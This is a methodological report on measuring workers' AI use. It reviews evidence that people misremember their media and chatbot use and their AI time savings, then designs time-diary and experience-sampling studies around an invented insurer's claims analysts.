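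The errors also follow no rule that would allow a simple correction. Across the studies, reported use was 1.21 times logged use, but the confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 1.54, so it is uncertain whether people overstate or understate their use on average. People tended to overstate time and understate the number of uses, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Facebook users did both. Self-reports can put people in nearly the right order even when the amounts are far off. In one small study in the meta-analysis, 45 participants reported an average of 73 minutes and logged 4, overstating their use by a factor of 18, yet the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.87.

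The other 40 effect sizes concern scales of problematic use, which measure signs such as excessive use or loss of control. Scores on these scales had a correlation of only 0.25 with logged use, and this varied little between studies. Someone who logs an hour a day can worry about it more than someone who logs six. An employer who gives staff a questionnaire on AI dependency should not expect the scores to show who uses AI most.

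The best-known single result shows a larger gap than the pooled ones. In a study by Junco, described in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* (Boyle, Baez and colleagues, 2022), students reported spending an average of 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their computers recorded 26. But there were only 49 students, 73% of them women. Only 17% of the students invited had completed the first survey, and fewer than half of those agreed to install the software. The software also didn't record use on phones or tablets, so a student who spent two hours a day on Facebook, mostly on a phone, could have answered correctly and still seemed to have greatly overestimated.

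Boyle and colleagues fixed the device problem by tracking 320 new students for two weeks on computers, tablets and phones. More students overestimated their time than underestimated it, and the largest overestimates were for the platforms they used most. Even yes-or-no answers were unreliable. 289 students said they had actively used Facebook in those two weeks, but only 206 logged any time on it.

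The length of the recall period also affects how closely reported use matches logged use. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, logged the phone use of 495 American adolescents for three weeks. Reported total screen time correlated with logged time at 0.45 when the question covered those three weeks and at 0.18 when it covered the past year. Some of the drop may be because the three weeks were unlike the rest of the year. For the three weeks, the average reported time was close to the average logged time (4.73 and 4.89 hours a day), even though many individual answers were inaccurate.

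The same study also shows that a log can mislead when it covers only some of the use people report. The adolescents reported about two and a half hours of gaming a day, and their phones recorded half an hour, but they said only a third of their gaming took place on phones. Comparing analysts' answers with the log of their employer's official assistant will be misleading in the same way if the analysts also use ChatGPT on their own phones.

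### How much AI people use, and how they use it

The few studies comparing remembered with recorded AI use suggest that people misjudge how they use a chatbot more than how much they use it. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the survey answers of 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. Sessions per day and minutes per session were about the same in both, though the survey group reported roughly 2.5 more sessions a week (confidence interval 0 to 4).

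The survey and the histories differed on what those sessions contained. The share of people who typically wrote a short paragraph to ChatGPT was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the histories, and the share who typically wrote one short sentence was 42 points lower. The median survey respondent named two kinds of task, but the median history contained four, with much more coding and translation. Voncken attributes this to people remembering long, worked-out requests and forgetting quick ones. That is plausible, and it would mean that recall questions miss much of the small-scale use that occurs throughout an office day.

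However, the thesis can't show that anyone remembered correctly. Voncken deliberately did not link answers to histories, and two groups can have the same median even if every individual is wrong. With 24 people in each group, the comparison could also miss moderate differences. The task counts depend on software that gave at least one correct label to only 63 of 100 test prompts, and scattered mislabelling makes a person's use look more varied than it is. The gap in prompt length is more convincing because measuring it only requires counting words.

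*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares each participant's account of how they use chatbots with their own chat history. It covers subjective personal questions, including ones about work and careers, and distinguishes eight roles that a chatbot can play. In four, the chatbot supplies an interpretation, a judgement, a decision or a finished text. In the other four, it helps users work these out for themselves. The 52 participants ranked the roles by how often they used them, and a language model then classified the 140,834 messages in their ChatGPT or Claude histories.

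Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing among eight roles would have produced six or seven. Participants also tended to underestimate their use of roles that hand over judgement. As a group, they ranked "decision-maker" third, but it was the most common role in their histories. They ranked "deliberator", which sets out considerations without deciding, second, but it was second to last in the histories. In 49% of cases where a role that hands over judgement was among the top three in a person's history, that person had left it out or ranked it near the bottom, compared with 19% for the other roles.

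Some of this mismatch may come from the classification. The model agreed with two human annotators on 72% and 74% of test messages, and participants may have understood the role descriptions differently. Afterwards, 92% of participants agreed that the report on their use was accurate, but this is weak support for the classification because they had just seen its results with examples chosen to illustrate them. Random labelling errors would not explain why people understated the delegating roles in particular. If analysts in claims work also understate these roles, asking them how much they hand over will underestimate delegation depth.

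Few people donate their chat histories. Of the 932 who started the survey by Cheng and colleagues, 139 qualified and 52 finished. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found no sign that donors were unusually heavy users in a group of established ChatGPT users, where donors and non-donors both sent a median of 1.18 messages a day. Donors could still differ from non-donors in how well they know their own habits.

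A much larger comparison provides less evidence about memory. Anthropic (2025), the company that develops Claude, had an AI interviewer question 1,250 professionals about their work. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation, meaning that it collaborates with them, and 35% as automation, meaning that it performs the task directly. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, 47% were augmentation and 49% were automation, with the rest unclassified. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that people think they collaborate with AI more than they do.

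But the two samples aren't comparable. Anthropic recruited the interviewees through crowdwork platforms, while the conversations came from Claude's users. Anthropic itself notes that the interviewees may use other chatbots for other tasks, and that users may rewrite the output elsewhere after a conversation that looks like automation. The interview percentages are also shares of people, while the Claude percentages are shares of tasks. Suppose the 65% only collaborated and the 35% only automated. If the automators had 1.9 times as many conversations each, the conversations would still split 47 to 49 even if everyone remembered their use correctly.

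The benchmark also changes. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic's January 2026 study again found a nearly even split, but with augmentation slightly ahead. Anthropic's comparison is consistent with the bias that Cheng and colleagues found, but adds little evidence for it.

### Remembered time savings

People can misjudge the time AI saves them by even more. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 experienced software developers in early 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could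 use it. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had shortened it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The measured times were also self-reports. After each task, the developers wrote down how long it had taken, although many also recorded their screens. The trial therefore compared many specific, recent reports with one general judgement at the end, and the two differed by 39 percentage points. This is encouraging for diaries, which collect the first kind of report. But poor memory may not fully explain the gap. No developer did the same task twice, so nobody had experienced the saving or loss directly. Even a developer who remembered every task perfectly would have had to average over dozens of hours of work and allow for differences in difficulty.

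Yu and colleagues located the mistake more precisely, using tasks that take under five minutes. Participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Their estimate of the time without AI was about right, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. But they expected the work to take 43 seconds with AI, and it took 86, mainly because writing the prompt took 49. So people may be able to judge how long work would take without AI, at least while they still remember doing it by hand. Experience with AI did not correct the error. Participants who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined than those who had worked alone to believe that it was faster.

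The slowdown is out of date. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, METR (2026) found that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. Some also struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR did not publish a new comparison of estimated and measured speed, so the 39-point gap should not be applied to workers using today's tools.

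Recent estimates of speed are much higher, but there is no measurement to compare them with. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of three times, while questions about the value of their work produced medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Both sets of answers could be accurate, since AI may speed up work that was hardly worth doing. Seven respondents answered ten times or more on at least two questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may do different work, but METR thinks it more likely that knowing about the gap made them more cautious.

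### Random error and error that depends on the person

What recall error does to a study depends on where the error comes from. Reported use is true use plus an error, so

covariance(reported use, outcome) = covariance(true use, outcome) + covariance(error, outcome)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the errors are random, meaning unrelated to true use or to anything else about the person, the last term is zero on average. The errors then only add noise, which weakens the correlation:

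observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between reported and true use

Suppose that at the invented insurer, analysts' true hours with AI correlate at 0.5 with the number of mistakes in their files. If their reports are as accurate as those in the meta-analysis, and the logs in that meta-analysis were accurate, a recall survey will find a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19. The insurer would need about 29 analysts to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. It would need about 215 to have the same chance of detecting 0.19, but it employs only 200. A recall survey that finds no link between AI use and mistakes is weak evidence that no link exists.

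Error that depends on the person is more dangerous, because it can create a false correlation. Suppose every analyst uses AI for five hours a week, but those who pride themselves on being up to date report seven hours and the others report four. If the proud analysts also rate their own productivity more highly, the survey will appear to show that heavier users are more productive, although everyone uses AI equally. A larger sample would only make this false result look more certain. Such errors can also cancel out a real relationship.

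Parry and colleagues do not settle which kind of error dominates, but they note that more studies point to systematic error. Accuracy varied with how much people used media and with their well-being. Boyle and colleagues found that young women were less accurate than young men, and that students were more likely to make large errors with each additional platform they reported using. By analogy, analysts who switch between several assistants may give less accurate estimates than those who use one.

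In a study by Zhao and colleagues, self-reports and phone logs led to different findings. Adolescents who reported more time on social media over the past year had slightly more symptoms such as anxiety and withdrawal, as rated by their parents, but the phone logs did not show this link. One possible reason is that distressed adolescents overstate their use. Another is that the reports covered a year and the logs only three weeks. The association was very small (a standardised coefficient of 0.05), but studies of technology and well-being often report effects of about this size.

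### What recall questions can still do

Recall questions can sort people into broad groups, but only roughly. Suppose the insurer asks all 200 analysts how much they use AI and picks the 50 who report the most. If reported and true use correlate at 0.38 and both follow a bell curve, about 21 of those 50 would be among the 50 heaviest users, compared with 12 or 13 if the insurer had picked at random. Five or six would be among the 50 who use AI least. This is accurate enough for choosing a range of users to interview, but not for deciding which analysts need retraining.

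Comparisons between departments are more reliable than comparisons between individuals, because random errors largely average out over a group. But they fail if one department systematically overreports or underreports more than another. A department whose manager praises AI may report more use than one whose manager disapproves, even if logged use is the same in both.

Trends can also be accurate despite large errors if the wording stays fixed. If analysts always overstate their hours by 20%, a true rise from 5 to 6 hours appears as a rise from 6 to 7.2, and the growth rate is still right. This requires the bias to stay the same, which is less certain for AI than for older habits. AI use becomes harder to count as it goes from a memorable experiment to a routine, and agents that run in the background make it less clear what counts as use. The bias may also change with a technology's reputation.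 Junco suspected that students overstated their Facebook use partly because the media portrayed young people as heavy users, and Boyle and colleagues point out that this stereotype later moved to other platforms. An insurer that repeats its survey every year could check a small sample against logs each time to see whether the bias has changed.

Short recall periods and broad answer bands help, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that recommends specific wording and multiple-choice answers. But better wording is unlikely to be enough to measure an individual's hours, or how often someone used an output without checking it. Checks are often shorter than the AI sessions they belong to and there can be dozens in a day, and people are worst at counting short, frequent acts.

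## Designing a work diary that records AI use

People filling in a time diary only have to go through one day in order, which spares them most of the arithmetic that makes recall questions unreliable. The American Time Use Survey, which has collected diaries by telephone since 2003, is the obvious model, but it can't yet measure AI use at work because it usually records paid work as one long entry.

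### How the American Time Use Survey records a day

The Census Bureau selects one person aged 15 or over from each sampled household and randomly assigns that person a day of the week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*. An interviewer phones the following day. If the call fails, the interviewer tries again on the same day of the week for up to eight weeks, so the questions are always about the previous day.

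Requiring workers to fill in the diary for an assigned day lowers the response rate but reduces bias in the results. In a 2001 field test, letting people switch to another day raised response by about four percentage points, but it produced too many Wednesdays and too few Fridays. A claims analyst who could choose her diary day would probably put it off when she was busy, and her AI use may be unusual on busy days. Westat, a research company, later found that diaries from Monday to Thursday are fairly interchangeable, so swaps among those days may do little harm. That finding concerns daily life in general, and an office with a Monday backlog would need to check whether it applies there.

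In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Questionnaire* (2024), the interviewer repeatedly asks, "What did you do next?" For most activities, the interviewer also asks where the activity took place and who else was there. In early tests, people often listed activities without giving times, so the Bureau added an instruction to estimate durations.

Interviewers then code the activities into 17 major categories, each with two finer levels, but they never code their own interviews. Other staff verify all the coding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics discards a diary if it has fewer than five activities, or more than 180 minutes that the person could not remember or refused to describe. The discarded diaries came disproportionately from older women, so a sensible quality rule can change who is represented. An employer should not copy the five-activity minimum for a half-day diary,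 because an analyst may spend a whole afternoon on two files.

Collecting one diary day per person is enough to estimate an average for a workforce, but not to describe any individual. Suppose the invented insurer collects one randomly assigned day from each of its 200 analysts, and the AI-in-use share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across diaries. The average then has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way (1.96 × 25 ÷ √200). The insurer could not use the same diaries to rank its analysts, since a low figure might only mean that someone was in meetings that day.

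### Work as a single entry

When a respondent to the American Time Use Survey reports working, the interviewer can choose a ready-made code, "Working at main job". Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025), interviewers and coders treat the high school day like the work day and leave out the individual activities within either. An analyst who spends the morning on injury claims and the afternoon on letters and meetings therefore appears as "work", "lunch" and "work".

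At the end of the diary, interviewers ask whether any other activities were part of the person's job. This question can identify a business lunch or an hour of evening reading as work, but it doesn't divide up the hours already recorded as work. The survey therefore provides total working time, the denominator of the AI-in-use share, but not the numerator.

Some researchers have filled the gap with information about occupations. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, combined American diaries from 2004 to 2023 with scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI. They found that people in more exposed occupations worked longer and had less leisure. In simplified form, their method estimates

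working time = *a* + *b* × AI exposure of the person's occupation + other factors

Exposure scores estimate how well AI suits the tasks in an occupation, so all 200 analysts at the insurer would have the same score, whether they used AI all day or had never opened it. Suppose managers began to expect faster decisions once AI became available, and all the analysts stayed 20 minutes later, including those who don't use it. The estimate of *b* could rise. It would fairly describe what happened to the occupation, but it would not show that using AI lengthens an analyst's day.

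Exposure also does not perfectly predict how many people in an occupation use AI, as Bick and colleagues found for insurance claims clerks. It does not measure how much workers delegate to AI or check its output.

### The AI questions proposed for 2027

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) plans to ask American Time Use Survey respondents about AI for two years from January 2027. It published a request for comments on 10 July 2026, and the comment period closed on 8 September. According to the notice, as quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), the questions are meant to find out whether people have used AI tools, for which tasks, how use varies between demographic and occupational groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, housework and leisure.

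FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that in July the Bureau was still seeking clearance from the Office of Management and Budget. It is unconfirmed whether the Office has since approved the questions. Their exact wording has not circulated widely. The public summaries describe only the aims, but the Bureau supplies the full proposal on request.

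The Bureau hopes to learn "when, how, and for which tasks people use AI tools", but how much it can learn about paid work depends on whether it also changes the diary. The notice describes the new questions as a module, which Woods and Denton (2025) define in *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey* as a temporary set of questions at the end of the regular interview. These questions could link AI use to a particular half-hour of homework or meal planning. If the diary still records work as a single entry, they could link AI use only to a block of several hours, unless they also ask how many of those hours involved AI.

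Even so, the module would be valuable. The survey is expected to produce about 8,520 interviews a year, so two years would yield about 17,000 if everyone received the AI questions and the response rate held steady. But an employer who wants to know how AI use is spread over the working day needs a diary that splits the work entry into episodes.

### One afternoon, two answers

The following afternoon of an analyst at the invented insurer lasts 240 minutes. In the ordinary diary it would be one entry, "work".

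| Time | Activity (invented) | Minutes | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00–1:40 | Drafts a letter with AI | 40 | Attended |
| 1:40–2:30 | Phone call with a customer | 50 | None |
| 2:30–3:30 | Answers email while an AI agent compares policies | 60 | Background |
| 3:30–4:10 | Has AI summarise a medical report and pastes the summary in unread | 40 | Attended |
| 4:10–5:00 | Meeting | 50 | None |

AI use is attended when the worker is engaged with the assistant, and it runs in the background when the assistant works on a task while the worker does something else. The afternoon has two AI-in-use shares:

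attended use only = (40 + 40) ÷ 240 = 33%

attended or background use = (40 + 60 + 40) ÷ 240 = 58%

The denominator is the analyst's time, so each minute counts once, even if she has three agents running or is drafting a letter with one assistant while another runs in the background.

Attended time is the better measure of how much of a worker's attention AI takes up, and it is closer to the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks about active use. Adding background time shows how much of the day AI was working for her, but that figure depends on the speed of the software. If a faster agent compared the policies in 6 minutes, the combined share would fall from 58% to 36%, even though she had handed over the same work. The insurer should publish both figures but not treat background minutes as a measure of delegation.

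The calculation also assumes that the worker used AI throughout each attended episode. If the analyst used the assistant for only 10 of the 40 minutes spent on the medical report, and arranged the file for the rest, attended use would be 50 minutes, or 21%. A diary can reduce this problem by asking whether the worker used AI for a small part of the episode, about half of it or nearly all of it. These answers are also bands, but they apply to an episode of known length from the same day.

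Neither share distinguishes the letter, which the analyst may have worked on closely, from the summary she never read. To distinguish them, the diary needs separate columns for how much she handed over and whether she checked the result.

### Asking about some episodes or all of them

One way to add AI to a diary is to ask detailed questions about a few episodes after the person has finished it. The American survey used this method in its well-being module, where a computer picked three activities at random and the interviewer asked how happy, tired or stressed the person had felt during each. A later version kept the questions almost unchanged from 2010, along with others on general health and satisfaction with life, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Expanded Time Use Survey Planned* (2011).

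Asking detailed questions about only three of the day's work episodes keeps the interview short. With four questions per episode, an analyst who reports 12 episodes answers 12 questions instead of 48. She also completes the diary before she learns which episodes the interview will cover, so she has less reason to leave some out.

Asking about only some episodes makes the estimates noisy. Suppose the insurer picks three of the five episodes in the example and asks about attended AI use. Because it asks about only three fifths of the episodes, it multiplies the AI minutes it finds by 5/3. There are ten possible selections. Three include both attended episodes and give a share of 56%, six include one and give 28%, and one includes neither and gives 0%. The average over all ten is the correct 33%, but no single selection produces it. The method can therefore estimate an average for the workforce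 but not a figure for one analyst.

The insurer must also weight the episodes, because three drawn from a day with 20 represent far more episodes than three drawn from a day with five. It also has to calculate AI use in minutes, because the two episodes that involve attended AI make up 40% of the five episodes but only 33% of the time.

The alternative is an AI column that people fill in for every episode. Many European countries use a paper diary divided into ten-minute lines, with columns for the main activity, anything else the person was doing, the place and the company. The British survey of 2014–15 added a column for using a smartphone, tablet or computer. A device column alone would not help, since an analyst sits at a computer whether or not she uses AI. An AI column works the same way and covers the whole day, but people have to fill it in on every line. It also reminds them about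 AI all day, which may change what they do or report.

The day reconstruction method, which Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, combines features of both. People first divide the previous day into episodes and make private notes to jog their memory. They then answer the same questions about each episode. This helps when recording AI use because the analyst recalls the medical report and what she did with it before she has to say whether she read the summary. The method takes longer than ticking a column, so it suits occasional days better than a continuous record.

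Background use needs its own question. An analyst who thinks of 2:30 to 3:30 as "email" may not mention the agent running in the background, and under the survey's usual rules the interviewer would not ask about it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that when activities overlap, the interviewer asks which was the main one and otherwise records the first one mentioned.

The American survey has had trouble recording simultaneous activities in general. Telephone interviewers would have to ask "Were you doing anything else?" after every activity, which quickly becomes tiring. People in early tests also could not say how long their secondary activities lasted. From 2003 to 2012, interviewers noted any secondary activities that people volunteered. A 2011 study found that these accounted for much less time than secondary activities in surveys that asked about them systematically. In 2012,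 the Bureau of Labor Statistics told interviewers to stop noting volunteered activities.

Childcare was an exception and offers a useful model. Parents often look after a child while cooking or watching television, so the interviewer goes back over the finished diary and asks "at which times or during which activities" a child was in the respondent's care. Before that, the interviewer asks when the first child got up and when the last went to bed, which limits the hours the question covers. The Bureau chose the words "in your care" to convey that the parent was responsible for the child and mindful of them, even while doing something else.

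A work diary could handle agents in the same way. The analyst would report when she started the first agent and when the last one finished, and then which activities she did while an agent was working for her. If she reported no agents, a follow-up question could be used to check once, much as Bureau of Labor Statistics interviewers do when someone reports no eating all day. Workers may not know when an agent finished, especially if they looked at the result an hour later, so the end time is one of the answers most worth comparing with a log.

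### Slots, free episodes and the time of completion

A diary can have fixed slots or let people enter their own start and end times. Fixed slots are easy to fill in and leave no gaps, but long ones distort short uses. In ten-minute slots, the afternoon above comes out exactly right, with attended AI in 8 of 24 slots. In half-hour slots the answer depends on the instructions:

| Rule for half-hour slots (invented afternoon) | Attended use | Attended or background use |
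|---|---|---|
| Record the activity that took up most of the slot | 2 of 8 slots, 25% | 4 of 8 slots, 50% |
| Tick the slot if there was any AI use | 4 of 8 slots, 50% | 6 of 8 slots, 75% |
| True share of time | 33% | 58% |

The first rule counts the last ten minutes of the letter as part of the phone call, while the second counts them as thirty minutes on the letter. Shorter slots reduce both errors but make the form longer, and eight hours in ten-minute slots take 48 lines.

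Letting people record episodes of any length avoids this rounding, but they then decide what counts as an episode. Williams and Kaplan (2024) report in *Note to Reviewer* that people in web tests of the American diary entered a median of 14 to 17 activities for the whole 24 hours, or about one every hour and a half. People also sometimes left out activities that were brief or seemed unimportant, and entries for work could include lunch and other breaks. A two-minute request to an assistant is brief and can easily seem unimportant, so people may leave it out.

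The design of the form may affect how much detail people give. Williams and Kaplan planned to give half of 1,500 people 15 boxes for their activities and the other half 22, to see whether more boxes brought more entries. An employer could run the same comparison in a pilot, and could also ask people to start a new entry whenever they begin or stop using AI. This would make the recorded minutes of AI use more accurate, but it would split the writing of a single letter into several episodes and so raise the episode count for heavy users of AI.

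Free descriptions let people report work the designer didn't foresee, but somebody has to code them. Choosing from a list is faster, though in the web tests people had difficulty finding their activities among the survey's categories, which have to cover everything Americans do. A claims office could get by with a list of perhaps a dozen tasks in the analysts' own words, plus a box for anything else.

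People tend to record less detail when they fill in a diary late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites research on other diary surveys in which people who completed their diary more than 24 hours after the day ended listed 14% to 25% fewer activities than people who completed it as they went along. At that rate, the diary for a work day with 12 episodes would list only nine or ten. Delay may not explain the whole difference, since people who put off a diary may also be less careful about it. In the American survey's own data, the Bureau found no major loss of quality that it could attribute to the length of the recall period alone.

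Filling in a diary continuously at work interrupts people and draws their attention to their AI use. A reasonable compromise is for workers to record the morning's activities before lunch and the afternoon's before going home. This suggestion is a practical judgement, since the evidence compares diaries completed throughout the day with diaries completed late and doesn't cover this schedule.

### Paper, screen or interviewer

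An interviewer can ask what happened between two entries, but is expensive. NORC, a research organisation, tested whether people could complete the American diary online without an interviewer. In its pilot, 790 people completed the diary and 60 of them gave interviews afterwards. According to NORC's *Evaluating a Web Mode for the American Time Use Survey*, web respondents reported about as many activities as telephone respondents had in 2022, but with longer durations and more unexplained gaps. People using mobile phones listed fewer activities than those using desktop or laptop computers.

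The web and telephone diaries came from different people in different years, so the format may not explain every difference between them. Phone users may also have had different days from computer users. Still, analysts who already work at a computer have little reason to complete a diary on a small screen. The web form can require the analyst to account for every minute before closing it, as the telephone system does, although some people might then stretch neighbouring entries to fill a gap.

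In a 2002 experiment with 450 people, sending out a paper diary in advance increased the effort required and improved neither the data nor the response rate. Training interviewers to be more conversational may not help much either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Attachment Q*, a study of recorded interviews, found limited evidence of a link between conversational techniques and data quality.

The tests gave mixed results on whether to show people a completed example. The Bureau dropped examples from its telephone instructions because they didn't match people's own days, but NORC recommended one for the web diary, where nobody is available to explain. An example is easier to match to people's days when they all have the same occupation. The insurer could show a sample afternoon with a letter, a phone call and an AI agent running in the background, and vary the amount of AI use in it so that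 analysts don't take one level as normal.

### How accurate diaries are

Researchers have often compared diaries with people's own estimates of their weekly working hours. In work published in 1994 and 2011, Robinson and colleagues found that the estimates tended to exceed the diary hours. In the 2011 study, the typical excess was about 5% to 10%, and people who claimed to work 75 hours or more a week overestimated by about 25 hours.

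Some of the gap between reported hours and diary hours among people who report the longest weeks may be a statistical artefact. Suppose an analyst who works 45 hours a week mistakenly answers 60. She is then counted in the long-hours group, and her diary makes that group seem to overstate its hours. Someone who works 60 hours and answers 45 drops out of the group. The group will therefore include many people who erred upwards, even if errors are random across the workforce. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs made this objection to Robinson's early results in 1998.

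Frazis and Stewart, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found another reason why the two measures differ. The official employment survey covers hours in one week each month, which usually has no major holidays, so people work longer in it than in an average week. For those weeks, the diaries and the estimates gave similar average hours. An employer who compares AI diaries with a recall survey should make sure that both cover the same days.

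Two kinds of self-report can agree and both be wrong, but the CAPTURE-24 study checked diaries against independent records. In Britain, 148 volunteers completed a standard European paper diary while wearing an accelerometer, which recorded movement, and a camera, which took a picture at least once a minute while they were awake. Gershuny and colleagues (2020) had usable diaries and camera records from 131 people, 124 of whom also had usable movement data. The average time people reported for different activities was close to what the cameras showed, and the records also agreed reasonably well for individuals.

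This is much better than the results for remembered media use, but the participants were volunteers who knew a camera was recording the same day, so they may have kept unusually careful diaries. The study also tested broad activities such as sleep, travel, housework and paid work. A movement sensor cannot distinguish an analyst who writes a letter from one who has AI write it, and even a picture of her screen may not show how much of the text she wrote.

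Diaries are weaker at capturing short events. In an earlier pilot, 14 people reported roughly twice as many activities when interviewed with their camera images as they had recorded in their diaries. Total times can still be fairly accurate, because omitting a two-minute activity barely changes an hour-long entry. Similarly, if an analyst forgets ten one-minute AI requests in an eight-hour day, her AI-in-use share falls by only about two percentage points. But her diary also omits the ten outputs, and if she used most of them without checking, her unchecked acceptance rate could be badly wrong.

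## Designing an experience sampling study: timing, sample size and questions

Diaries tend to miss two-minute requests to an assistant. Experience sampling can capture them because researchers ask people at random moments whether they are using AI, then use the share of "yes" answers to estimate the share of time they spend using it.

### Why moments can measure time

In the invented afternoon from the diary example, the analyst worked for 240 minutes and spent 80 of them in attended AI use. If her phone prompts her at a random minute, the chance that it falls in one of those 80 is one in three, the same as her AI-in-use share. Over many prompts, the share of "yes" answers settles near this probability, so nobody has to know when an episode began or how long it lasted. A prompt is as likely to fall in any of 20 requests lasting two minutes each as in a single 40-minute session, so short uses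 count in proportion to the time they take.

The argument only works if every working minute has the same chance of selection. A study that sends no prompts before ten o'clock, for example, misses any AI use before then. If a part-time analyst who works four hours a day gets as many prompts as a colleague who works eight, each of her minutes is twice as likely to be in the sample, so the insurer should either halve the weight of her answers or send her half as many prompts.

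### From looms to pagers

Factories used the idea long before psychologists did. In the 1930s, L. H. C. Tippett, a statistician doing research for the British cotton industry, wanted to know how much of the time looms stood idle. Timing them continuously with a stopwatch would have taken a lot of labour, so observers walked through the weaving shed and noted at a glance whether each loom was running. If 200 out of 1,000 glances fell on a stopped loom, the looms were idle about 20% of the time. American engineers adopted the method in the 1940s and later named it work sampling. Researchers went on to use it in hospitals and offices.

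An observer can see whether a loom has stopped, but not whether an analyst looking at her screen is checking a summary or thinking about something else. In the 1970s, the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Reed Larson began asking people themselves. *Being Adolescent* (1984) describes a study in which 75 high-school students carried pagers for a week and, at each signal, filled in a short form about what they were doing, who was with them and how they felt. The signals came at random moments within blocks of about two hours. Like Tippett, Csikszentmihalyi and Larson treated the share of signals as a share of time, and they reported that the students spent 29% of it on productive activities such as classes, homework and jobs. In 1989, Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre used the method with 78 working adults.

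Asking people directly lets researchers learn about their intentions and judgements, which a study of deference to AI needs to capture. But the results then depend on people responding and being honest.

### When to send the prompts

Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2018) distinguish three schedules in *Using Experience Sampling to link Software Repositories with Emotions and Work Well-Being*. Researchers can prompt people at random times, at fixed intervals such as every hour or day, or after a particular event such as a meeting.

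Random prompts are well suited to estimating the AI-in-use share, but purely random times can bunch together. Like Csikszentmihalyi and Larson, the insurer can divide the day into blocks. For a working day of seven and a half hours, it would send one prompt at a random minute in each of five 90-minute blocks. This spreads the prompts across the day and gives every minute a 1 in 90 chance of selection. Two prompts could still arrive a few minutes apart, one at the end of a block and one at the start of the next. Requiring a gap of, say, 15 minutes would prevent this but make minutes near the boundaries slightly less likely to be selected.

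Fixed times are easier to plan around, and people may find them less annoying, but office routines also follow the clock. If the claims team meets at eleven every day, hardly anyone will be using AI when prompted at eleven, and everyone may be using it to catch up at half past eleven. Analysts who know when the next prompt is due can also arrange their work around it. Fixed times work better for questions about a whole day, because the exact minute matters less.

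Work activity varies by weekday as well as by hour. At the software company Kuutila and colleagues studied, developers sent about ten more chat messages on the busiest day of the week than on the quietest. The insurer should therefore run its study over whole weeks.

Event-triggered prompts would appear whenever an analyst closed the assistant or received an output from it. They work well for collecting details about episodes of AI use, because the analyst still remembers what she asked for and what she did with the result. They can't provide the AI-in-use share, because they arrive only when AI is in use. An analyst who uses AI for five minutes a day and one who uses it for five hours would both report AI use at 100% of their prompts.

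Counting the prompts sent when a worker uses an AI assistant doesn't measure the share of the workday spent using it, since 13 uses could take 13 minutes or most of the afternoon. If the software also records when each use starts and ends, it can supply that share without the prompts. The employer's software also can't send a prompt when someone opens a chatbot on a private phone.

Random prompts have the opposite weakness. They select episodes in proportion to their length, so they overrepresent long sessions in any count of outputs. Suppose that in a working day of 450 minutes, an analyst makes twelve one-minute requests and uses each result unread. She also has one 60-minute session, which produces a single letter that she checks. On average, the two schedules would give these results:

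| Invented day | True value | Random prompts | A prompt after every use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-in-use share | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| Unchecked acceptance rate | 92% | 17% | 92% |

She left 12 of the 13 outputs she received unchecked, or 92%. But the twelve short requests took up only 12 of her 72 minutes with AI, so only 17% of the random prompts that reach her while she is using AI will arrive during one of them. An insurer that wants to measure both the share of outputs left unchecked and the share of AI time they take up needs to prompt workers at random times and after uses of AI, or to ask at each random prompt about the outputs received since the last one. Prompting after every use would exhaust heavy users and might discourage them from using AI at all, so the software should select a random fraction of uses.

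### How many people and how many prompts

The insurer plans to send 5 prompts a day to 150 of its analysts for 10 working days, the median length in the review by Peeters and colleagues. If analysts answer 75% of the prompts, it will receive

150 × 5 × 10 × 0.75 = 5,625 answers

These answers come from only 150 people, so the sample is smaller than the number of answers suggests. Someone who uses AI heavily will say "yes" repeatedly, so her thirtieth answer adds less information than a first answer from somebody new. Kuutila and colleagues caution that ordinary statistical tests assume independent observations, but a person's stress today, for example, depends partly on their stress yesterday.

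The margin of error has to allow for this:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] )

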